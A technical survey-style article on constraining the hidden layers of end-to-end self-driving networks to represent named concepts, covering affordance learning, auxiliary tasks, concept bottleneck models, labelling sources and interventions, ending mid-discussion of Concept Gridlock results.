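# Training a Driving Network's Hidden Layers to Represent Explicit Driving Objectives

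## Hidden layers in driving networks and what it means to constrain them

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor input, such as camera images, into a path for the car to follow or into steering and braking commands. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the values they compute together form the network's representation of the scene. Ordinary training specifies what the output should be but not what any hidden value should mean. Several methods constrain hidden values during training so that a given value represents something an engineer can name, such as a stopped vehicle ahead or the risk of collision on a particular path.

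As early as 1989, a single network called ALVINN, with one hidden layer of 29 units, followed roads using a camera and a laser range finder (Kapse, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, 2026). Industry mostly built its driving systems from separate modules instead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), identifies the conceptual turning point as UniAD, a 2023 network that organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final planning task.

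### Modular systems and end-to-end models

A modular system splits driving into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Each stage passes the next one something a person can read. Perception produces a list of objects with their positions and classes, prediction adds where each object is likely to go, and the planner uses that list to choose the car's path. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty such modules. When a modular car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can check the object list for an obstacle that wasn't there.

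Later stages cannot use anything the readable list omits. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street the car should slow down, since a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting it. For a modular car to handle both cases, the perception engineers must have included "ball" among the detectable objects, and the control engineers must have set a different penalty for hitting it in each setting. An end-to-end network can in principle learn to use such cues by itself, including ones nobody would think to list, such as the headlights of a hidden car reflecting off other objects at night.

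Guan and colleagues call any learned system "end-to-end" if its training optimises the mapping from driving inputs to a final action or plan. Such a system can have internal structure, and many current models keep top-down maps or object lists inside them. A network with constrained hidden layers is therefore still an end-to-end model.

### One scene, from sensors to path

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane, and the lane beside it is free. An encoder, the first part of the network, compresses the camera images into a hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$. Another part proposes several candidate trajectories, or possible paths for the next few seconds: stop behind the vehicle, move into the free lane, or continue without slowing down. The network then combines $\mathbf{h}$ with each candidate $\tau_i$ to produce hidden values $\mathbf{z}_i$, from which it computes a score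 for that candidate. The car follows the candidate with the highest score.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, describe a planner of this kind, which they ran on a real car. In their notation the choice is

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}}, \qquad \hat{i} = \arg\max_i \; R(E(\mathbf{h}, \tau_i)),$$

where $E$ produces $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $R$ turns it into a score for how human-like the path is. Their planner starts from the object list of a perception module, so it covers only the later part of the chain; a fully end-to-end model has a camera encoder in front.

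Other models produce a path without scoring candidates. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of output head: those that select among candidates, those that compute one path directly, and those that generate a path by refining random noise. Having candidates makes it easier to attach meanings to the network's values, because "leads to a collision" can be true of driving on and false of changing lane in the same scene.

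If the network scores stopping at 2.1, changing lanes at 1.8 and driving on at −4, the car stops. An engineer cannot tell from these three numbers whether the network detected the free lane, or even the stationary vehicle.

### What imitation learning leaves open

Most end-to-end models learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers and adjust the network's weights until its output matches what the humans did. For a network that outputs a path as $T$ future positions, a simple version of the training loss is

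$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert^2,$$

with $\hat{y}_t$ the planned position and $y_t$ the human's. A scoring planner instead learns to give human-like candidates the highest score; Kenny and colleagues trained theirs on 80 hours of expert driving.

The hidden layer appears nowhere in this formula. It affects the loss only through the path that comes out at the end, and many different hidden layers produce the same path. Write the network as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ computes the hidden layer and $g$ does the rest. Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply the hidden layer by it, and let $g$ begin by undoing the multiplication:

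$$g(f(x)) = (g \circ A^{-1})(A f(x)).$$

The two versions of the network give the same output for every possible input, so their loss is the same and more driving data cannot distinguish them. But a unit that used to track the distance to the vehicle ahead may now hold a mixture of that distance, the car's own speed and the position of the kerb.

According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), perfect optimisation on infinite data would give a supervised classifier or a GPT-style language model the same last hidden layer every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. The layer would hold the same information, but individual units would not represent the same parts of it. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that the theorem needs models with exactly equal output distributions, which independently trained models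 almost never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations. None of these theorems is about driving planners, but there is no obvious reason why a loss on the path alone would constrain a planner's hidden layers more tightly.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can produce identical output with very different internals. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from conventional gradient training. Each hidden unit's behaviour is itself an image, so the researchers could look at every unit, and they found dramatic differences between the two networks. However, these are toy networks,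 and the paper is a position paper.

### Two networks that both brake

Suppose the human driver in the recording braked in the scene with the stationary vehicle. Network A brakes because its hidden values track a vehicle in the lane and a shrinking gap. Network B brakes because there is a loading-bay sign at the kerb, and drivers in the training recordings often braked near such signs. Both networks produce the same plan on this recording.

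*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with two identical driving networks. One receives images that include the dashboard's brake indicator light, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach low training loss, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. This rule is useless on the road because the light comes on only after somebody brakes.

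That example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also report measurements by Wang and colleagues from a photorealistic driving game. Two networks had the same architecture, but one also received the car's past positions. This network predicted held-out human driving better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When it drove, however, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

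More recent planners have the problem in a milder form. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited SparseDrive, a planner that keeps an internal entry for each detected road user, by removing one entry at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. It used a rule based on time to collision, overlap with the car's drivable corridor and object class to decide which objects could physically matter. Those objects had 9.5 times the influence of the others, so SparseDrive mostly responds to the right things. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the path as much as a genuine cause did.

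### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Whether a test exposes network B depends on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop evaluation compares a planned path with recorded driving, which stays the same whatever the network plans. In closed-loop evaluation, usually run in a simulator, the network's actions affect what happens next.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they are poor at distinguishing the two networks, which both get full marks for matching the human's braking. A third network that moved smoothly into the free lane would get a large error, even if the lane change was just as safe. Guo and colleagues found that suppressing the irrelevant objects in SparseDrive changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 m, so a developer could hardly tell from those measures whether the planner depended on roadside clutter.

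Closed-loop tests also catch errors that build up. A car that drifts slightly towards the kerb soon receives images unlike any in the human recordings, where nobody drifted. Tampuu and colleagues call this distribution shift. Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM scores planned paths on real recordings for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users do not react to the car, so Guan and colleagues treat its scores as proxy evidence.

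Even a closed-loop test exposes Network B only if the route contains a loading-bay sign without a stationary vehicle, or a stationary vehicle without a sign. Nobody can test every such combination, which is one reason to look inside the network as well.

### Why anyone wants readable internals

The most ordinary reason is debugging. Guan and colleagues note that the component responsible for a failure can be harder to find in a jointly trained model than in a modular system, and that the reasons for the model's successes may be equally unclear.

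The information is more immediately useful to a safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over. Kenny and colleagues gave their planner a layer of named concepts and displayed their values inside the car during tests on closed courses and private lots. At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The display showed the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rising just before each stop, although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

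Their test with a cyclist is more worrying. The car stopped safely every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to engage self-driving from lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist and that a separate rule-based system had stopped the car, so anyone judging by the car's behaviour alone would have trusted the planner.

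Developers also need evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Guan and colleagues find that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a systematic review, describes a pedestrian detector with a deliberately structured hidden layer that engineers can analyse in advance and use in the safety argument. The review cautions that such designs need extensive domain knowledge and may not scale to more complex decisions.

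### Three arrangements of the hidden layer

Labels can enter a driving network in two quite different places, or stay out of it entirely. In outline:

```
Unconstrained layer
  sensors → encoder → hidden layer → scores → path

Auxiliary task
  sensors → encoder → hidden layer → scores → path
                           └→ labelled prediction

Bottleneck
  sensors → encoder → hidden layer → named concepts → scores → path
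```

When a layer is unconstrained, training uses only the driving loss, which leaves the layer's content undetermined, as discussed above. Anyone who wants to know what the layer represents has to examine the trained network.

An auxiliary task is an additional prediction that the network learns from the same hidden layer, such as the positions of other vehicles. The training loss becomes a weighted sum, which *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes, leaving aside the extra term for its own task, as

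$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}^{(k)}.$$

Each $\lambda_k$ sets the weight of auxiliary task $k$. Many well-known planners are trained this way. *PRISM* (2026) lists UniAD and VAD among the driving models that supervise intermediate tasks, and *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) adds TransFuser and DiffusionDrive, which learn to detect other road users and segment a top-down map.

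The formula rewards the network for having the labelled information in its hidden layer, but not for using that information to drive. Network B could achieve a low value on both losses by learning to identify the stationary vehicle perfectly from one part of the hidden layer, even if its scores depended on the loading-bay sign, which it encodes in another part.

A bottleneck blocks that route. Kenny and colleagues replaced the scoring layer $R$ in their trained planner with a concept classifier $C$ followed by a new scoring layer $R'$, so that each candidate's score is $R'(C(E(\mathbf{h}, \tau_i)))$. The new scoring layer receives only the values of the named concepts, so the loading-bay sign can affect the car only by changing one of those values, and an engineer can see the change. A concept value can still be wrong, as it was when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose on an empty stretch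 of road, but the engineer sees the value the planner used.

Guan and colleagues draw a related distinction based on what remains in the car after training. Auxiliary supervision is a labelled prediction that shapes the hidden layer during training. Engineers may then delete it, so that it adds no computation while the car drives. An auxiliary interface, such as a map of occupied space or a list of objects, stays visible while the car drives. It can help with debugging and safety monitoring, but it may slow the system down and need its own calibration. A bottleneck is always an interface, because the car cannot choose a path without it. A side branch can also be an interface, but its display may mislead people about why the car acted. The screen could correctly show a stationary vehicle ahead as the car brakes, even though the car was responding to the sign at the kerb.

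## Choosing what the layer must represent and where the labels come from

Bottlenecks and auxiliary tasks both need labels, so someone must decide before training what the labelled values should describe. A value could reasonably represent "distance to the vehicle ahead" or "avoids a collision", but knowing one is not enough to determine the other.

### Four kinds of content

In the scene with the stationary vehicle and the free lane beside it, a labelled value could hold any of the following:

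| Kind of content | Example | Depends on | What an engineer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement relevant to action | 20 m to the vehicle ahead | the scene | whether the network located the vehicle |
| Reason for an action | "obstacle ahead" | the scene | which fact the network connects with stopping |
| Manoeuvre | "change lane left" | the candidate trajectory | what the car is about to do |
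| Objective | "do not collide" | the scene and the candidate trajectory | what the network expects a path to lead to |

Driving researchers often call the measurements affordances, a term from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) defines them as attributes of the environment that limit which actions are allowed. For example, a gap of 20 m limits how much the car can speed up.

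A value for "do not collide" has to take into account the car's speed and path as well as the gap. At 20 km/h the car can stop comfortably within 20 m, while at 80 km/h even hard braking takes about 35 m. Reasons are ambiguous labels, because the same obstacle can be a reason to stop or to change lane. Manoeuvre labels are the least informative, since they mostly repeat what the chosen path already shows.

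### Scene facts under the name of goals

Much of the work framed around goals or intentions has the network represent facts about the scene. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) describes its task as goal-directed driving, but the values it gives the planner include the distances to the vehicle ahead and the nearest stop sign, and the state of the nearest traffic light. The destination is supplied separately as a series of waypoints. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) train a layer to represent 17 explanations for what a driver is about to do. Typical explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection" and "road is clear ahead on the left lane", describe the road and the car's position on it. The concepts displayed in Kenny and colleagues' test car, such as "close to cyclist",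 also describe the scene.

These systems represent their driving objectives outside the trained layer. Sauer and colleagues began with a list of things the car must not do, including running red lights, driving on the pavement and hitting pedestrians, and worked out which facts a car needs in order to comply. Their network predicts only those facts. The trade-offs between objectives are written into a hand-coded controller, which ranks an emergency stop for an obstacle above a stop for a red light. The controller brakes for an obstacle once the network's probability passes 0.7 but requires 0.9 for a red light, because the researchers considered crashes more serious.

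If the car hits the stationary vehicle while the layer shows the correct distance, the engineer can rule out a detection failure but can't tell whether the planner predicted a collision. A separate collision score for each candidate trajectory, trained on labels computed by a fixed rule, would show whether it did. But a wrong collision score alone would not show whether the network failed to detect the vehicle or miscalculated the braking distance, so a developer who needs both kinds of information needs both distance and collision labels.

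### Thirteen indicators for a motorway

*DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) was designed as a middle ground between a modular system and a network that maps an image directly to a steering angle. Its network takes a camera image and outputs 13 numbers. One is the angle between the car and the road. Seven apply while the car is inside a lane. Four of these are distances to lane markings, and three are distances to the vehicles ahead in the car's own lane and the two adjacent lanes. The other five measure the same kinds of distances while the car is crossing a marking.

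The training data came from TORCS, a racing game. A person drove for 12 hours while the game recorded 484,815 images and the true value of each indicator. A short program turns the indicators into driving commands, steering by the rule

$$\text{steer} = C\left(\theta - \frac{d}{w}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle to the road, $d$ the distance from the lane's centre line, $w$ the road width and $C$ a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. When the car approaches a slower vehicle, the program checks whether the left lane is free, then the right, and slows down if neither is. To change lane it replaces the current centre line with that of the new lane. An engineer can therefore trace a lane change around the stationary vehicle back to two or three numbers.

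The system drove in the game without collisions. Its average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 m for lane markings but 4.7 m for the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Its estimates of vehicle distance became noisy beyond 30 m, which Chen and colleagues judged sufficient because the car never exceeded 72 km/h.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, wrote that the intermediate layer in Chen and colleagues' 2015 paper reduced control accuracy by "40% or more". They cite the paper but give no calculation, and Chen and colleagues report no such loss. The nearest comparison in the 2015 paper favors the intermediate layer, because a network that mapped images directly to steering handled empty tracks easily but often hit the car ahead in traffic. That comparison is unfair, though, since the direct network learned traffic from just over 80,000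 images and had no hand-written program to help it. The 40% figure is not good evidence that readable layers make cars drive worse. Kim and Canny's objection that the layer's vocabulary is limited and ad hoc is better, since it doesn't include traffic lights, pedestrians or junctions.

### Six affordances for a city

Sauer and colleagues extended the approach to city streets in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their system, Conditional Affordance Learning, predicts whether the car must make an emergency stop and whether there is a red light. It also predicts the speed shown on a sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. The angle and the centre-line distance depend on the route, because a car turning left at a junction should follow a different line from one going straight on. The network therefore has separate outputs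 for left, right and straight, and the navigation command selects between them.

The network was trained on about 240,000 images from one simulated town and tested there and in a second town. On the hardest task, driving among other cars and pedestrians, it completed 83% of trips in the training town, the same as an imitation network with no such layer. In the new town it completed 64%, against 38% for the imitation network and 24% for a modular system. The abstract's "up to 68 %" improvement appears to be the relative gain from 38% to 64%. In the new town it also drove 26 km between collisions with pedestrians, while no competitor reached 3 km, but it hit static objects slightly more often than the imitation network. The system also has a carefully tuned controller, so its results can't be attributed to the affordances alone.

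The layer helped the team diagnose a failure that would have appeared only as bad steering in an imitation network. In one weather condition the car occasionally drifted off a straight road, and the team found that tree shadows were causing errors in the predicted distance to the centre line.

### Actions paired with explanations

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) labels scenes with reasons for driving actions rather than measurements. Its dataset, BDD-OIA, contains 22,924 five-second clips of busy scenes on real roads, each with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowdworkers marked which of four actions were possible (go forward, stop or slow down, move left, move right) and which of 21 explanations applied. The left and right categories combine turns with lane changes because turns alone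 were too rare.

More than one action can be correct. For the stationary vehicle, an annotator could mark both stopping and moving left, and choose "obstacle: car" as the explanation for stopping. But the list of explanations has no entry for a free left lane. It has "no lane on the left", "obstacles on the left lane" and "solid line on the left", so a free lane is indicated only by zeros for all three. An engineer who sees those zeros can't tell whether the lane is free or the network missed a car there.

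Xu and colleagues trained one network to predict actions and, as an auxiliary task, the explanations for them. Raising the weight $\lambda$ of the auxiliary task from 0 to 1 improved the F1 score for actions (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) from 0.675 to 0.734. The score for the rare leftward actions rose most, from 0.419 to 0.630. The explanations were much less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.422 overall and 0.208 when every category counts equally. Training on the explanation labels evidently helped the network choose actions without making its explanations reliable.

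### Where the labels come from

Simulators supply exact labels with the least effort. They can also produce accidents on demand. Sauer and colleagues provoked rear-end collisions in a tenth of their training episodes because the network would otherwise never have seen one. But the labels are exact only with respect to the rule that defines them. Their label for an emergency stop is true when an obstacle lies inside a rectangle 8.2 m long and 4 m wide in front of the car, so a vehicle 9 m away doesn't count at any speed. The larger problem is that simulated scenes don't look like real ones. When Chen and colleagues ran their game-trained network on smartphone videos, it still tracked lanes well, but its vehicle estimates were noisier, probably because real cars look different from those in the game.

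Rules can also label recorded drives automatically, using motion sensors, object positions or maps. *Affordance Learning In Direct Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Uwabeza Vianney and Cao, 2019) combined Google Street View images with road attributes from OpenStreetMap as a cheaper source of training data. Maps can supply labels such as the number of lanes, but they don't show whether a vehicle is stopped in one.

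Labels computed from a car's motion record only the action the driver chose and omit others that were possible. A driver who went straight may also have been able to change lanes. When Xu and colleagues computed such labels on BDD100K, the collection from which they built their dataset, they got 6,773 images of going forward and 4,258 of stopping, but only 111 of moving left and 94 of moving right. A network trained on these labels learns that moving left is almost never an option. Its F1 score for leftward actions was 0.133, compared with 0.522 for a network that could predict several actions at once.

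Human annotators can judge what was possible, but they are expensive and make mistakes. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations from BDD-OIA, leaving 7,946 training images, compared with the 16,082 used by Xu and colleagues. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labeled "traffic light is green" with no traffic light in view, possibly because annotators worked on whole clips, while networks usually receive only the last frame, when the light may no longer be visible. The published label counts are also odd, with "obstacle: rider" listed 5,255 times and "obstacle: car" only 233 times, in scenes that average almost twelve vehicles each.

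Smaller datasets can be annotated more carefully. Karuppasamy and colleagues passed 1,568 clips around their annotators three times, settled ambiguous cases using votes and comments from ten people, and corrected under 1% of the videos. But agreement between annotators doesn't establish why the driver acted. Someone who watches a car brake behind a stationary vehicle will naturally give the vehicle as the reason, even if the driver was reacting to a loading-bay sign.

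Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could provide labels at a fraction of the cost. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built a vocabulary of 643 sentences from traffic scenarios written by GPT-3.5 and human captions from the nuScenes driving dataset. They then used CLIP, which measures how well a sentence matches an image, to score every sentence on every frame.

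Crowdworkers checked the three most frequent concepts for each short video. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of videos from nuScenes and 90% of those from Comma2k19, a mostly motorway dataset. All three were correct in only 23% of individual judgements for nuScenes and 19% for Comma2k19. The full breakdown implies that 58% and 52% of the displayed concepts were right, respectively, which is poor for a layer engineers are supposed to trust. Karuppasamy and colleagues add that earlier language-based methods fail in driving because they don't capture position and direction, which are both needed to tell whether the left lane is free, for example.

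More recently, *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making* prompts GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, with detailed questions about road conditions, pedestrians and nearby objects. The resulting descriptions add details that the human labels in BDD-OIA lack. However, GPT-4V receives only the last frame of each clip, and a single image rarely shows whether a vehicle is stationary or moving slowly. Models that accept video should do better, but a developer would still need people to check a sample of the labels.

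### When the list lacks a concept

Let $c(x)$ be the list of labelled values for a scene $x$. A planner that receives only $c(x)$ must act the same way in any two scenes with the same values, $c(x_1) = c(x_2)$. If the scenes require different actions, the planner will get at least one wrong, no matter how accurate the values are or how much data it has.

None of the six affordances in Conditional Affordance Learning describes the neighbouring lane, so a queue at a junction and a broken-down van with a free lane beside it can produce identical values. The car stops in both cases, and it stays behind the van even though it could use the free lane to pass.

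The motorway indicators cover the neighbouring lanes only ahead of the car, so just after overtaking they don't show whether there is room to move back in. Chen and colleagues assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic and used a timer, so the program treats the lane as free once enough time has passed. This worked in the game but would be dangerous on a real motorway, and the assumption is not visible in the 13 indicators. When the team moved to real European streets, most images had no lane markings, so they had to drop the lane-based indicators and predict the positions of the nearest cars on the left, on the right and straight ahead.

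Xu and colleagues are not very worried about such gaps. They argue that the set of explanations for an action is fairly small, and that engineers can add unusual cases, such as a broken tree limb in the road, as they come up. Tampuu and colleagues think an exhaustive list is very hard to write, because different road and traffic conditions make different information relevant. Adding a concept also takes work, since somebody has to go back through the old recordings to find out where it was absent and where nobody had looked for it. BDD-OIA has a catch-all label, "obstacle: others", which would cover the tree limb, but it would also cover a cardboard box that a car might reasonably drive over.

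With an auxiliary task, leaving out a concept limits what the engineer can interpret more than it affects the car's driving, because the hidden layer can still carry the missing information to the planner. A bottleneck passes only the listed concepts to the planner, so the planner loses that information too, unless training encodes it in the numerical value of another concept. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning* treats eliminating hand-made lists as the ultimate goal, but values that nobody chose would presumably have no names.

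### Criteria for a vocabulary

The designer first needs to decide what someone reading the layer should be able to find out. Measurements are best for checking perception, and objectives are best for checking what the planner expected from each path. It then helps to go through the car's available actions and ask which value would permit or rule out each one. Doing this for "change lane left" would have exposed the gap in the six affordances.

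Every concept should be something the car's sensors can detect and two annotators would mark the same way, so "close to the vehicle ahead" needs a specified distance or time. Each concept also needs enough examples. In Karuppasamy and colleagues' data, the explanation "nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" occurs with a right turn only twice, which is too few for training or testing.

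A shorter list can work better than a longer one. Echterhoff and colleagues tested random subsets of their 643 sentences on Comma2k19. With 100 sentences, their model predicted the distance to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 0.22 m, against 0.97 m with the full list. They suspect the full list did worse because it contains near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk". The exact optimum means little, since the subsets were random and the model also received past distances to the vehicle ahead. Still, near-duplicates make a layer harder to interpret, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

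Finally, a developer can look for missing concepts before training by searching the recordings for pairs of scenes with identical labels where the human drivers acted differently. Such a pair doesn't always reveal a missing concept because, as Chen and colleagues point out, one driver will follow a slow car where another overtakes it. A person therefore has to check whether the scenes in each pair really differed.

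## Making every decision pass through named concepts

A developer who has chosen a vocabulary of concepts, say "approaching stopped vehicle" and "left lane free", still has to build a network in which the values of those concepts decide what the car does. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its standard form. Researchers had built such models by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues used X-rays and photographs of birds to test whether a modern network could have a layer of named concepts without losing that accuracy. Others later tried the design in driving.

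### From input to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps, $x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$. One part of the network, $q$, turns the input into $k$ concept values, and a second part, $r$, computes the output from those values alone:

$$\hat{c} = q(x), \qquad \hat{y} = r(\hat{c}).$$

To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units, one for each concept, and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept's label. The network needs these labels only during training and afterwards predicts the concepts itself.

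In their first task, the network grades arthritis severity from knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Radiologists had scored ten concepts for each image, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. In the second, the network identifies 200 species of bird from photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers replaced each one with the majority label for that species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label, even in a photograph that hid its wings. Driving is closer to the X-ray task, because "left lane free" has to be labelled separately for each scene.

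### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, each part learns on its own from the true labels:

$$\min_q \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(q_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \min_r \sum_i L_Y\big(r(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $L_Y$ measures the error in the output. The decision part $r$ is trained only on correct concept values, but in use it receives $q$'s predictions, some of which are wrong. If $q$ often missed cyclists, $r$ could not have learned that a low value for "close to cyclist" is only weak evidence that no cyclist is nearby.

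Sequential training deals with this by training $q$ first, in the same way, and then training $r$ on $q$'s predictions, so the decision part can learn to give an unreliable concept less weight. The concepts are the same as in independent training because the output loss never reaches $q$.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once:

$$\min_{q,r} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(r(q(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(q_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

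In joint training, the output loss also changes the concept values. A unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" can drift away from its label wherever that improves the driving, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

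Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network without concept labels, and one that predicted the concepts as an auxiliary task:

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as auxiliary task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

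On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and bottleneck models matched the ordinary network with far fewer training images. Koh and colleagues describe the bird results as comparable too, but that overstates how well the independent and sequential models did, since they misidentified over a third more birds than the ordinary network. Joint training recovered most of the difference by letting the concepts change. Using the concepts as an auxiliary task worked best on the birds, so the concept labels were useful there and the restriction to 112 values reduced accuracy. A bottleneck would probably reduce a driving network's accuracy very little if the concepts contained nearly everything the decision needs. The radiologists' ten measurements did, because doctors grade arthritis from those same measurements.

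### Changing a concept by hand

In a bottleneck model, an engineer can test what the network would have done had it not detected a stopped vehicle by overwriting that one concept value, leaving the others alone and running $r$ again. This is called an intervention, and an ordinary network has no obvious place to make one. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who realises that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the image. She sets the value for "bone spur" to zero, and the model computes a new grade. When they simulated an expert who corrected some of the model's concept mistakes, its accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

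Nobody can correct concept values by hand in a moving car, so in driving, engineers change them mainly to diagnose the planner's decisions. An engineer replays a recording of an unexplained stop, sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checks whether the planner would have driven on. The planner recomputes its concepts many times during a manoeuvre, so a test of the whole manoeuvre has to hold the value at zero throughout.

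These interventions change a value inside the model but nothing in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not treat the arthritis. Likewise, an engineer who changes a value and sees the planner drive on learns something about the planner, but still has to check the road to find out whether driving on was safe.

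The method also requires that information reach the output only through the concepts. In a network with an auxiliary task, overwriting the predicted concept has no effect on the decision, because the decision never used that prediction. Some models feed both the concepts and the original input to the decision part. Changing a concept in these models affects the decision, but the engineer can't isolate that effect, because information about the same stopped vehicle may still arrive through the original input.

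*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) finds that joint training gives higher accuracy before any intervention but makes interventions less effective. The loss functions suggest this result, because joint training adapts $r$ to the way $q$ uses each value, even if that differs from the value's stated meaning. A correct value entered by hand may then be unlike any that $r$ has received. The same paper distinguishes soft concepts, which can take any value from 0 to 1, from hard concepts, which $q$ rounds to 0 or 1 before passing them on. Rounding prevents leakage, in which a value carries information beyond its stated meaning, but lowers predictive accuracy. A compromise is to treat each soft value as a probability, draw several random sets of zeros and ones, and average the resulting outputs.

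Interventions also require reasonably accurate concepts. Koh and colleagues write that when a model predicts a concept badly, the predicted values may not match the true concept, and they would not expect changing those values to give meaningful results. This condition matters for the planner that Kenny and colleagues put on the road.

### Concept Gridlock

The 643 traffic sentences that Echterhoff and colleagues collected were the vocabulary for a driving model now usually called Concept Gridlock, after the title of their paper. For each video frame $x$ and sentence $s$, it computes a similarity score with CLIP's image encoder and text encoder:

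$$\text{sim}(x,s) = \frac{g_{\text{image}}(x) \cdot g_{\text{text}}(s)}{\lVert g_{\text{image}}(x)\rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{text}}(s)\rVert}.$$

The 643 scores for each frame go into a Longformer, a network for long sequences, which compares each frame with its neighbors in an eight-frame window. It predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The training loss measures only the error in these two predictions, not how well the scores match their concepts, so the meaning of the scores depends entirely on CLIP.

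Echterhoff and colleagues wanted to find out why a driver's behaviour changes. If the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks, another car may have cut in, or the driver may have started to prefer a smaller gap. A change in the concept scores at the same moment would suggest that another car cut in.

They compared the concept scores with unnamed features from three image networks (ResNet, ViT and CLIP's own image encoder), each followed by a Longformer, and with an earlier model called GapFormer. The table gives the average errors when the researchers trained a separate model for each prediction, with distances in metres:

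| Input to the sequence model | Comma2k19 steering | Comma2k19 distance | nuScenes steering | nuScenes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| ViT features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ResNet features and concepts | 0.37 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 4.80 |
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

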